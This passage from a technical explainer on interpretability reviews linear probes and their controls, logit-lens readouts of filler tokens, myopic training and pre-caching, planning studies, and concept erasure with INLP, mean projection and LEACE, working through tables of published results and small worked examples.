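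According to Belinkov, the main limitation of probing is that the probe has no connection to the model once the experimenter has saved the activations. The probe's score doesn't depend on the model's answer. A better probe or a stricter control doesn't change this, so testing whether the model uses the value requires a different method, such as erasing the direction the probe found.

### What a failed linear probe leaves open

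A probe can fail even when the model has the value at that position, because the probe's labels may not match how the model represents it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example. Researchers trained linear probes on a small transformer that had learned to play Othello. Probes that predicted whether each square held a black or a white disc reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, the probes reached 99%.

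A value can also lie on a curve. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that some language models place the days of the week on a circle, and both the numbers in two-digit addition and the elements of the periodic table on spirals. A regression that predicts the day as a number from 1 to 7 does badly on a circle, because day 7 is next to day 1. Two linear regressions, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine, would recover the day. The evidence about elements is a problem for our example, because the recommended regression assumes that atomic numbers lie roughly along a line.

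The probe could also fail because the value is at a different layer or spread thinly over many positions, or because there may be too few training examples. Brauer and colleagues note that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and can't detect information in attention patterns or in directions that don't correspond to any token. It helps to run the probe where the value must be present, such as just after the text states "74". If the probe fails there as well, its failure at the dot isn't evidence that the value is absent.

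### Controls for a claim about position

The controls so far test whether a value can be decoded at all. A claim that the dots are special also requires running the same readout at other positions.

| Where to run the same readout | What a high score there would mean |
|---|---|
| Plain word vectors of the question | The probe can do the lookup by itself |
| The columns over "tungsten" and "carbon" | The value exists before the dots, which may hold copies |
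| The end of the question and the answer position, without filler | The value forms without any dots |
| Dots placed before the question | The experiment has a fault, since the causal mask keeps the question out |
| The right dot, with labels from other questions | The score comes from what is common to all the questions |

The comparison is fair only if every position gets the same number of training examples, the same kind of probe and the same held-out elements. Training a separate probe for each position is also best, because values can change format as they move. If a probe trained at the "tungsten" column also works at the dot, the two positions share a format, which is some evidence that attention carried the value over with little change.

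Another problem is that a single probe trained on vectors from many positions may learn to recognise the position and guess from that. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with such a case. Its probes predict whether copying in a hidden state from written reasoning will correct a wrong direct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along a state is.

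The paper uses two control tasks. In one, all states at a position get the same random label, so the probe can predict the label only by recognising the position. In the other, the real labels are shuffled among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks the link between labels and individual states. The score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random successful state above a random failed one. All 50 probes score higher than the second control, by 0.284 on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they decode information about the individual state as well as its position.

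### Reading numbers at the dots

*Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Bharadwaj, 2024) is an early attempt to read what a model computes at dots that replace written reasoning steps. Bharadwaj trained a four-layer transformer on the 3SUM puzzle, mixing examples with written steps and examples with dots. On the dot examples, the logit lens showed mostly numbers from the puzzle in the first two layers and mostly dots by the fourth. The second-ranked token in the last layer was often the written step that the dot had replaced. However, half of the training examples had written steps where the others had dots, so a model that gave some probability to the written format would also rank the written step second, whether or not it used that step to solve the puzzle.

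The large models in *Reading Between the Dots* had no such training on dots, which removes this explanation. Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 1,000 two-element questions with ten dots each, and it got 244 right. Their maps show, for every cell in the filler region, the share of questions on which the top number is the target. The two numbers and the sum appear in the order described earlier, and the strongest cells on the 244 correct answers were these:

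| Value | Strongest position | Layer | Top number is exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number (74) | The label "Filler:" before the dots | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second number (6) | A dot | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum (80) | The answer position | 59 | 88.5% |

Only the second number peaks at a dot. The first number peaks at an ordinary word that introduces the dots, and the sum peaks at the position that outputs it. The general pattern also holds for counting filler, for 50 dots and for Kimi K2. A different readout, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a change in a state would propagate through the later layers. It gave the same three peak cells, with scores within two points. The exact positions are less stable. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a higher-precision version of DeepSeek V3, the peak for the second number moved four positions to the right, in a row of only ten dots.

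The 88.5% for the sum is unsurprising, because the model is about to output the sum on exactly these questions. The sum's absence from the map of wrong answers is unsurprising too. If the model is about to answer 79, the top number at the answer position will be 79, whatever went wrong earlier. The filler region provides a better test. Pooling the readouts over that region, Brauer and colleagues found the sum among the top two numbers for 21.7% of correct answers and 2.0% of wrong ones. The figures for Kimi K2 were 11.2% and 0.7%. Both addends were in the top two more often when DeepSeek V3 was wrong (55.4%) than when it was right (34.0%), partly because the sum rarely took up one of the two places when the answer was wrong.

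They conclude that the model usually retrieves the two facts but fails to combine them. This is a reasonable reading, but the test detects only the exact sum. A model would count as not having formed a sum if it added incorrectly and got 79, or if it formed 80 in a format the lens can't decode.

In the runs without filler, the researchers applied the lens only at the end of the question and at the answer position. The two addends were weaker than the sum there and not clearly separated, which suggests that filler changes how the model lays out the addends. But these maps don't cover the columns over "tungsten" and "carbon", so they don't show whether the numbers were already present before the first dot.

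The systems of equations provide a different kind of evidence because they contain no facts to retrieve. Over 1,824 correctly answered problems, the lens ranked the middle value of the chain (79 in the earlier example) among the top two numbers at the filler 82% of the time, but ranked the number given in the prompt (50 in that example) that high only 2% of the time. So the filler is not just holding a copy of the numbers in the prompt. However, the variable that equals 79 is defined before the question, so the model could have computed 79 at the definition and copied it to the filler.

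For the same task, the researchers compared 500 problems in each of three conditions: no filler, 25 filler dots, and written reasoning. With the dots, the intermediate values appeared across the filler in the same layer order as at the answer position without filler. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The researchers take this to mean that filler spreads out the model's ordinary single pass and doesn't imitate written steps, though they describe the comparison as visual, not quantitative.

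### When the readout is another language model

Brauer and colleagues also wanted a readout for an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. They sum the logit-lens scores over the later layers and all filler positions, after subtracting the average over questions to remove tokens that always score highly. They then give the top 50 tokens to another language model, which names the numbers involved. The first four tokens in one such list were the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "filler" and "93", with "5" and "Np" a little further down. The question was presumably about neptunium (atomic number 93) and boron (atomic number 5).

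On two-element questions that DeepSeek V3 got right, both numbers were already the top two numbers in the list 35.2% of the time. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the success rate rose to 82.3%. A judge this capable raises the old worry about powerful probes, so the researchers ran several controls:

| What the judge received | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| The full list | 82.3% | 90.0% |
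| Numbers only | 36.4% | 73.1% |
| The full list, with the two correct numbers replaced by random ones | 39.2% | 28.2% |
| No judge: top two numbers in the list | 35.2% | 74.1% |

As a control, the judge received the list from a different question instead. On questions with ten dots, its success rate fell to zero, from 82.4% for DeepSeek V3 and 86.7% for Kimi K2. The judge was therefore not guessing from the prompt or from general knowledge of such questions.

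The researchers conclude from the other controls that the judge selects numbers from the list rather than generating them, which seems only partly right. With the correct numbers removed, the judge still gave both of them for 39.2% of the DeepSeek V3 questions, and it could only have worked them out from the remaining tokens, such as names of elements. For example, it would report 74 if the list for a row of dots contained only the name "tungsten". In such cases, the judge was doing the lookup that the experiment was meant to find in the model.

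This doesn't matter much to an auditor, who wants to know what the model is working on and can use any clue. But a claim that the dots hold the number itself should rest on the score without a judge. That score is fairly strict, since among the DeepSeek V3 questions where the top two numbers missed at least one addend, the list still contained the second addend 77% of the time, at a median rank of third. On the systems of equations, where the variable names are nonsense and offer no clues, the judge added almost nothing to the score.

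### Averaging over positions

Baherwani and colleagues had Qwen3-235B count the variables in short pieces of code, averaged its activations over all 100 filler tokens, and trained linear probes to predict the correct count from the average. They compared animal names as filler, which helped the model a lot on this task, with Fibonacci numbers, which helped it little.

| Layer | Animal names | Fibonacci numbers | No filler |
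|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 15 | 59.3% | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| 30 | 67.3% | 54.0% | 53.3% |
| 45 | 60.7% | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| 60 | 65.3% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| 75 | 70.0% | 54.7% | 56.0% |
| 90 | 69.3% | 44.7% | 48.0% |

Chance accuracy is 20%. The filler that helps more also makes the answer more decodable, at every layer tested from 15 onwards. The differences are less precise than they look, because the figures are all multiples of 1/150, which suggests only about 150 test problems. If so, at layer 75 the probe made 105 correct predictions with animal names and 84 with no filler, a gap of about two and a half standard errors if we treat the two as independent. Fibonacci numbers differ from the no-filler baseline by only two problems at that layer. The baseline also has no filler span to average over, so its activations must come from other positions.

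When they probed a single position, Baherwani and colleagues found no meaningful signal, and they take this as a sign that the computation is distributed over the sequence. To see what averaging does, write the probe's scores for the averaged activation as

A · (1/n) Σ hₜ + b = (1/n) Σ (A hₜ) + b

Applying the probe to the average gives the same result as applying one matrix at every position and averaging the scores. Suppose each position carries the same faint trace of the answer, mixed with noise that is independent across positions. Averaging 100 positions leaves the trace unchanged and shrinks the noise by a factor of ten. The probe can then succeed on the average even though it fails at each position separately, and it is fair to call the answer "distributed".

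But suppose each filler position responds to a different variable in the code. No single position holds the count, but the sum over positions does, and an average is that sum divided by the number of positions. On this task, the experimenter would then have done the model's counting by averaging, so the pooled result can't establish that any position, or even the model, computed the count.

A pooled probe thus supports a claim about the filler as a whole, but not about any particular position in it. To locate the value more precisely, an experimenter could average over blocks of ten tokens and compare the blocks, or train on a few positions side by side without averaging them. The judge in *Reading Between the Dots* also works from scores summed over the whole filler region, so its success rates have the same limit, and only the cell-by-cell maps locate a value at a position.

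## Finding out why a value is present at a position

A probe that passes these checks shows that 74 is present at a position, but not why. The model may have computed the number for use at a later position, for its next prediction, or only because the same weights run at every position. Telling these explanations apart requires examining how training shapes the activations.

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The atomic number of tungsten, a heavy metal, is 74." The model has to predict a comma at "tungsten", where knowing the number doesn't help, and then has to predict 74 at "is". If the column over "tungsten" retrieved the number early, the column over "is" could copy it. But training scores each position only on its own next token, so it isn't obvious how a model could learn to retrieve the number early.

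### How later predictions shape earlier positions

Training adds up the losses at all positions and adjusts the weights to reduce the total. The weights are the same everywhere, but it helps to picture a separate copy θᵢ at each position i. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, the gradient of the total loss is

∇L = Σ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, over all positions i and all j ≥ i

The terms with j = i improve position i's own prediction, and those with j > i exist because position j reads position i through attention. For example, a wrong prediction at "is" sends a gradient back into the column over "tungsten", which pushes the weights towards producing 74 at that position.

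*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two reasons an earlier position could hold information that is useful later. In pre-caching, the model computes features at a position because later positions will need them, even if they are irrelevant to the next token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that help most with the next token also happen to help later positions. For example, "tungsten" is sometimes followed by its atomic number, as in "tungsten (74)", so a model might retrieve 74 at "tungsten" in case the number comes next, and a later position could then use it.

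### Myopic training

To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues train a model without the terms for j > i. They call this myopic training, and it works as follows:

1. The model runs over the text as usual, and later positions read earlier ones by attention.
2. The loss at each position sends a gradient down that position's own column. This gradient also adjusts the weights that turn earlier states into keys and values.
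3. The gradient stops at the earlier states themselves. The software treats them as constants, so a later loss can't change how the earlier columns computed them.

A myopic model can use any information in an earlier column, but training never pushes it to put extra information there for later positions, so it can use only breadcrumbs. An ordinary model uses earlier columns in the same way and has also learned to prepare for later positions. The difference between their losses, which Wu and colleagues call the myopia gap, therefore measures how much this preparation reduces the loss.

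They first tried this on an artificial task where preparing for later positions is useful. Each position receives a random number x and a switch. If the switch is off, the right output is x. If it is on, which happens with probability p, the right output is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous positions. A position's own output never depends on sin(10x) for its own x. But a two-layer transformer does much better if each position computes that value in the first layer, so that later positions only have to add ten of these values in the second.

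With p = 0.3, the ordinary model had a loss of 0.003 and the myopic model had a loss of 1.03, while always answering zero gives 1.26. With p = 0.01, the losses were 0.096 and 1.10. About 90% of the sines go unused by later positions at that setting, but the ordinary model still learned to prepare them. Linear probes found sin(10x) at x's own position after the first layer. The probes could not have computed it themselves, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear relationship.

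On natural text, the effect was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design from scratch:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| New model reading the ordinary model's past states | 3.26 |
| No information from earlier positions | 5.33 |

Reading earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one, so breadcrumbs alone provide about 94% of the benefit. The model in the third row could use all its computation to predict the next token, because another model had already processed the earlier positions. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, which suggests that the ordinary model loses little accuracy on the next token by preparing for later ones.

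In the Pythia family, the gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters up to 2.8 billion, the largest model tested. These runs started from ordinary pretrained models and continued for a fairly short time, so the gap also reflects how quickly each model adjusted to myopic training. All of these models are old and very small by current standards. If the trend continues, pre-caching should matter more in a model like DeepSeek V3, but measuring it the same way would mean training such a model again.

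One of their experiments tests something close to our row of dots. They trained GPT-2-sized models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, written with the last digit first and padded with zeros to a length of either five or ten. The extra zeros are filler, since predicting them requires no arithmetic. With the longer padding, the ordinary model did better and the myopic model did substantially worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that only the ordinary model learned to compute at the zeros, and that the longer input made it harder for the myopic model to attend to the right digits. This is good evidence that gradients from later positions can teach a model to use filler, at least when the filler is in the training data.

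A newer result suggests that predicting the next token and storing information for later positions compete when the same position does both. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) inserted an extra token after every input token and had the model make its predictions there, so that the original positions could specialise in storing information. This lowered the loss at every model size they tried, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion. Part of the gain came from the extra computation. A control model that had the same extra tokens but still did both tasks at the same positions achieved 0.048 of the 0.068 reduction. The remaining 0.020 is hard to explain if the features most useful for predicting the next token are always the ones most useful to later positions.

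### Features that come from shared weights

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes another way an unneeded value can appear, called circuit sharing, which Wu and colleagues did not separate out. A model may learn to compute a feature at positions where it is useful, and because the weights are the same at every position, it then computes the feature at other positions too.

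Their method splits the training signal for a single cell of the grid, at layer k and position i. They calculate the gradient of each loss twice, once normally and once with the gradient blocked at that cell. Write ∇ℓⱼ for the normal gradient and ∇ℓⱼ* for the blocked one. Then

direct = ∇ℓᵢ − ∇ℓᵢ*

pre-cached = Σ (∇ℓⱼ − ∇ℓⱼ*), over all j > i

shared = Σ ∇ℓⱼ*, over all j

The three parts add up to the full gradient with respect to the weights. The direct part comes from the cell's effect on the next token, the pre-cached part from the cell's effect on later tokens, and the shared part from paths that don't pass through the cell.

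To explain a particular feature, Rofin and colleagues fully train a model and fit a linear probe to find the direction that represents the feature. They then train the model again from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order. At every step, they calculate how far each part of the update moves the activation along that direction towards its final value, then add up these contributions over the run.

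They applied this to a small transformer trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Some squares on the board affect which moves are legal next, and others don't. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for the contribution of each signal to the model's representation of the squares:

| Training signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
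| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The direct contribution is indistinguishable from zero for the squares that don't matter to the next move. Pre-caching contributes, and shared weights probably contribute more. These results come from a single training run on a board game, but they give a plausible reason why probes find so much information at a position that isn't needed to predict what comes next.

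Rofin and colleagues also trained four-layer language models on simple children's stories. The myopic models had a loss of 3.29, against 2.53 for the ordinary ones. That gap of 0.76 is about six times the gap in GPT-2, a much larger model, so the gap doesn't depend on model size alone. The models trained for only 1,000 steps, and the myopic ones may have learned more slowly. Features for parts of speech and grammatical roles came mainly from the direct signal. A feature for a token's position in the story depended more on pre-caching, at least in the middle layers.

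### Which features predict future tokens in Gemma 2

Retraining a large model twice is too expensive, so for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, Rofin and colleagues used an approximation that needs only the finished model. They took about 14,600 features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many directions, most of them inactive on any given text. They removed each feature at a position where it was active and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

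Q = (total change in predictions of later tokens) / (change in the prediction of the next token)

Features with a low Q mostly affect the next token, and those with a high Q mostly affect later tokens. A feature for the article "An" had a Q of 0.011, while one for class and method definitions in code had a Q of 13,711. Features at both extremes tended to concern code or the formal structure of text.

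They then trained linear readouts to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. At every distance tested, features with a higher Q aligned less with the directions that the readouts used, so the features that a readout uses to predict future tokens tend to be the ones that help with the next token. If pre-caching were the reason that future tokens are decodable, the readouts should have relied most on features with a high Q.

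Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, which may overstate it. The result is a correlation across features, and Q describes what a feature does in the finished model, not which signal produced it during training. The readouts were also trained on general text, where much of what can be predicted five tokens ahead is probably topic and grammar. A model could pre-cache something as specific as an atomic number without affecting that average much. Still, the result means that a successful readout of a future token is poor evidence that the model prepared it for later.

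### How far ahead do models plan?

Studies of planning test whether a model chooses a later word early and then writes text that leads to it. Their estimates of how far ahead models plan vary widely, partly because the studies measure different things.

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models and measured the mutual information between a summary of the activations over the prompt and a summary of the final-layer state at a later output position. On an artificial grammar, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by ten tokens ahead. When the task was to find a path through a network, it stayed high, and on short paths the prompt activations carried more information about the second intermediate stop than about the first. They suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal. Training models to predict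 several tokens at once made no consistent difference, which is relevant because Monea and colleagues count DeepSeek V3 among the models trained this way.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues rightly don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. The earlier and later states both depend on the prompt, so their summaries can share information even if the model computes everything it needs at the later position.

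*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) applies probes to written reasoning and finds that their accuracy declines over the next eight tokens. The probes predict further ahead only on tasks such as Parity and Cycle, where the reasoning follows a regular pattern. Their success on these tasks doesn't necessarily show planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though producing that sequence requires no planning.

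Experiments that change the activations are a stricter test. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) count a feature as planning only if it points to a future token and if suppressing it early changes the next token, changes the words in between and removes the future token from the output. Given a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", Gemma-2-2B continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The features for "habit" mattered only at the last step, so the model had improvised the rhyme. Earlier research found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhyme for this prompt. When writing code, Gemma-2-2B sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even within one program.

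Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The 14-billion-parameter model usually produces "an", because it already represents "accountant". Setting the features for the planned noun to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases where a model had got the article wrong. This is planning, but the representation of "accountant" is also a breadcrumb, because it directly helps the model choose between "a" and "an" as the next token. A representation of a future word can therefore be decodable and causally used and still be a breadcrumb.

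The clearest case of a decodable value that the model doesn't use comes from Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*. They studied couplets and looked at the line break after the first line. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, linear probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations there. They then replaced those activations, at all layers, with ones from a prompt with a different rhyme:

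| Model | New rhyme after replacing the line break | New rhyme after replacing the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2% | 75% |

Only Gemma-3-27B uses the information at the line break. The other two models retrieve the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they predict the rhyming word. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may simply attend to that last word and accumulate information about its sound. The test used five pairs of prompts, but the difference between 67% and 2% is too large for the small sample to matter much.

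### What each explanation predicts

A decoded future answer may thus be preparation for a later position, a by-product of other computation, or a correlate, meaning that the probe infers the answer from something else that is present. The explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes the decoded value and nothing else:

| Why the value is decodable | Effect on the next token | Effect on the later answer |
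|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Little or none | Changes to match the new value |
| By-product of predicting the next token | Changes | Changes only if a later position reads the value |
| By-product of shared weights | Little or none | Changes only if a later position reads the value |
| Correlate | No change that fits the new value | No change that fits the new value |

In a row of dots, the next token is the same for every question, so information about tungsten doesn't help predict it. Breadcrumbs in the strict sense are therefore an unlikely explanation for a 74 at a dot in the middle of the row. Shared weights are a more plausible alternative to preparation. The weights that produce the sum at the answer position also run at every dot, where they have access to the same question, so they may start computing the sum there whether or not anything later uses the result.

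If changing the value at the dot changes the answer, the model uses the value, but this doesn't establish that the model learned to compute it there for that purpose. The value could have started as a by-product that the model then learned to read at a later position. This distinction matters little for a claim about what the model does now. It matters more for predicting what the model will do on other tasks, because a model that has learned to prepare answers at idle positions may do so on many tasks.

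If changing the value has no effect, the value may be an unused by-product or a correlate. The model may also hold copies of 74 at several dots, in which case changing one copy might do nothing even though the model uses the number.

The predictions also depend on changing only the decoded value. If a dot holds only the name "tungsten" and the answer position retrieves 74 itself, replacing the dot's whole state with one from a question about iron would still change the answer to 32. A more specific test must remove or change the number and leave the name in place.

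## Erasing a decoded property and watching the behaviour

A linear probe that reads 74 at a dot uses only some of the directions in the dot's activation. An experimenter can delete those directions, leave everything else in place, and let the model finish. If the answer depends on the number at that dot, accuracy should fall. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method, which tests causally whether the model uses the information a probe can decode.

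### The procedure

Elazar and colleagues worked with BERT. In their main experiment it sees a whole sentence and has to output the word at each position, which it does correctly 94% of the time. For each of six grammatical properties, such as part of speech, they did the following:

1. They trained a linear probe to check that the property is decodable. If it isn't, there is nothing to erase.
2. They found the directions that carry the property and projected them out of the activations.
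3. They ran the rest of the model on the altered activations and measured its accuracy on words.
4. They removed the same number of random directions instead. Any deletion can do some damage, so only damage beyond this level is evidence that the model uses the property.
5. They gave the correct label back to the model as an extra vector of 32 numbers, and retrained the output stage to use it. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the drop.

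One complication is that the retraining in the last step can itself improve the model. For four of the six properties, the repaired model did better than the original.

### A projection by hand

Write h for the activation and w for the direction to remove. The projection, in the form that Barez and colleagues give for a single direction, is

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Suppose activations had two dimensions and a probe read the atomic number along w = (2, 1). In the tungsten question, the dot's state is h = (3, 4). Then h·w = 3×2 + 4×1 = 10 and ‖w‖² = 5, so we subtract (10/5)w = (4, 2) from h and get (−1, 2). The probe's new reading is −1×2 + 2×1 = 0.

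In a question about iron, the dot's state is (1, 3). Here h·w = 5, so we subtract w once and get (−1, 2) again. The two states differed only along w, so they are now identical and no readout of any kind can distinguish them.

Another tungsten question asks for a product instead of a sum and has the state (5, 0). Its reading was also 10, and the projection takes it to (1, −2). The two tungsten states are as far apart as before, so the projection preserves the difference between sum and product. In a real model, the states for tungsten and iron would differ in many directions, including those that carry their names, so removing one direction would not make them identical.

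### Three ways to choose the directions

Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an algorithm from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. It trains a linear classifier with weight matrix A and then replaces every activation by

h ← (I − A⁺A) h

where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. The term A⁺A h is the part of the activation that the classifier uses. The algorithm then trains a new classifier on what is left, projects again, and continues until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common label. One round is rarely enough. If the average states of two classes differ by (2, 1) and the classifier reads only the first coordinate, the classes still differ by 1 in the second. INLP guarantees that the classifiers it has removed are useless. That no other linear classifier would work is an empirical finding, which depends on how well the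 last one was able to learn.

Mean projection, from Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, deals with two classes in one step. It projects out the difference between their average activations,

w = μ₊ − μ₋

so that both classes end up with the same average. In a test on word vectors, this removed the linear information about gender with one projection, where INLP needed 10 to 15. With n classes, it takes n − 1 projections.

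Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why equal averages matter. If every class has the same average activation, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy. The converse also holds. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), meets this condition with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. For a single numerical property z, such as the atomic number, their formula reduces to

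r(h) = h − c · cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

Here μ is the average activation, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and c contains the covariance of each activation coordinate with z. For numerical properties, the guarantee covers only least-squares regression. For a property with k categories, c becomes a matrix, and LEACE removes at most k − 1 directions.

The matrix Σ⁻¹ lets LEACE change the representation less than mean projection does. Suppose the first coordinate is a and the second is a + z, where a is a useful quantity, z is the property to erase, and each is independently +1 or −1 at random. Only the second coordinate varies with z, so mean projection sets it to zero, which also removes its copy of a. LEACE subtracts only z and leaves a in both coordinates. The average squared change is 1 for LEACE and 2 for mean projection.

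### What the erasure leaves behind

All three methods remove only linear information. Ravfogel and colleagues found that INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on the gender associations of words from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still got 85.0%. After mean projection, the neural network's accuracy was 81.6%. The later layers of a transformer are also nonlinear, so they may recover information that a linear probe can't.

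*Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to erase nonlinearly encoded information as well, using a neural-network probe to choose its projections. But a property hidden from one nonlinear probe may still be readable by another. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that hiding a property from every nonlinear probe would also destroy other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

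The linear guarantee concerns expected loss, so a linear classifier can still be accurate when the guarantee holds. Suppose one class has nine states at +1 and one at −9, and the other has nine at −1 and one at +9. Both classes average zero, so they meet the condition, yet a cut at zero classifies 90% of the states correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a related point about ranking scores such as the AUROC.

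The guarantee also holds only over the data as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender may be unreadable across a set of biographies but still readable within the nurses' biographies. Similarly, an eraser fitted to all two-element questions could leave 74 readable in those where the other element is carbon.

### Probe accuracy and use

Elazar and colleagues' results for BERT were as follows. The column on guessing gives the accuracy of always choosing the most common label.

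| Property | Guessing | Probe | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
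| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for the task was about 0.09 (p = 0.871). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with only six properties a correlation would have to exceed 0.8 to reach significance. The phrase boundaries are more convincing evidence, because a probe can decode them far better than chance, but erasing them makes BERT very slightly better at its task.

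Even this result applies only to the last layer, where the erasure took place. In a version of the experiment that hid the word from BERT, erasing phrase boundaries in the middle layers did some harm, so the model may use them earlier and keep them afterwards.

The type of error can be as informative as the number of errors. After the researchers erased part-of-speech information, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final" in some sentences. Of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT replaced 200 with nouns or verbs before the erasure and 3,982 after it. We would expect a model without part-of-speech information to confuse word classes, but have no reason to expect this pattern from general damage.

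### When accuracy drops

Erasing grammatical relations removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations. Removing 738 random directions was nearly as harmful, so it's hard to say what caused the drop to 7.1%.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties with all three methods. Each cell shows word accuracy after erasing the property and then, after the slash, with equally many random directions removed:

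| Method | Grammatical relations | Part of speech, 45 labels | Part of speech, 12 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

INLP removed between 240 and 779 directions, and the other methods between 12 and 45. For two of the three properties, INLP did less harm than random removal, so under the procedure's rules it provides no evidence that BERT uses them. The two more precise methods showed a clear but much smaller effect every time. Erasing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 7 points with LEACE, compared with 85 with INLP. Restoring the correct labels brought accuracy on words back up to 96.6% after LEACE, but only to 87.1% after INLP. The figures come from single runs, but most of the gaps are too wide for that to matter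 much.

An imprecise eraser can also mislead researchers about which layer of a model relies most on a property. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from BERT one layer at a time, the damage was greatest at layer 6 with INLP, which removed 360 dimensions, but at layer 11 with LEACE, which removed only 17.

Even a precise eraser removes some information about anything that correlates with the property. Elements with high atomic numbers tend to be heavy, and many are radioactive, so deleting the direction that best predicts the atomic number also deletes some information about weight and radioactivity. A drop in accuracy is better evidence if the same erasure doesn't impair the model's answer to a question that mentions tungsten but doesn't require its atomic number.

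### When accuracy doesn't drop

If erasing a property has no effect, the model may still use it, because there is a copy elsewhere or the eraser missed part of it. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) built a case where the right answer was known in advance.

Their models judged whether one sentence follows from another in pairs that differ by a single noun phrase. "She ate an apple" implies "She ate a fruit", but the implication reverses if both sentences are negated. The label depends on exactly two features: the relation between the swapped phrases (more general, more specific or unrelated) and whether the context reverses the direction of the implication. The researchers erased each feature with INLP from the one vector that the model's final classifier reads. For a version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the results were:

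| Erased with INLP | Probe before | Probe after | Change in task accuracy (from 79.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between phrases | 80.6% | 40.2% | +0.1 points |
| Direction of the context | 87.7% | 41.4% | −0.1 points |
| Both together | 64.5% | 20.5% | +0.3 points |
| The correct label itself | 78.1% | 40.6% | −1.6 points |

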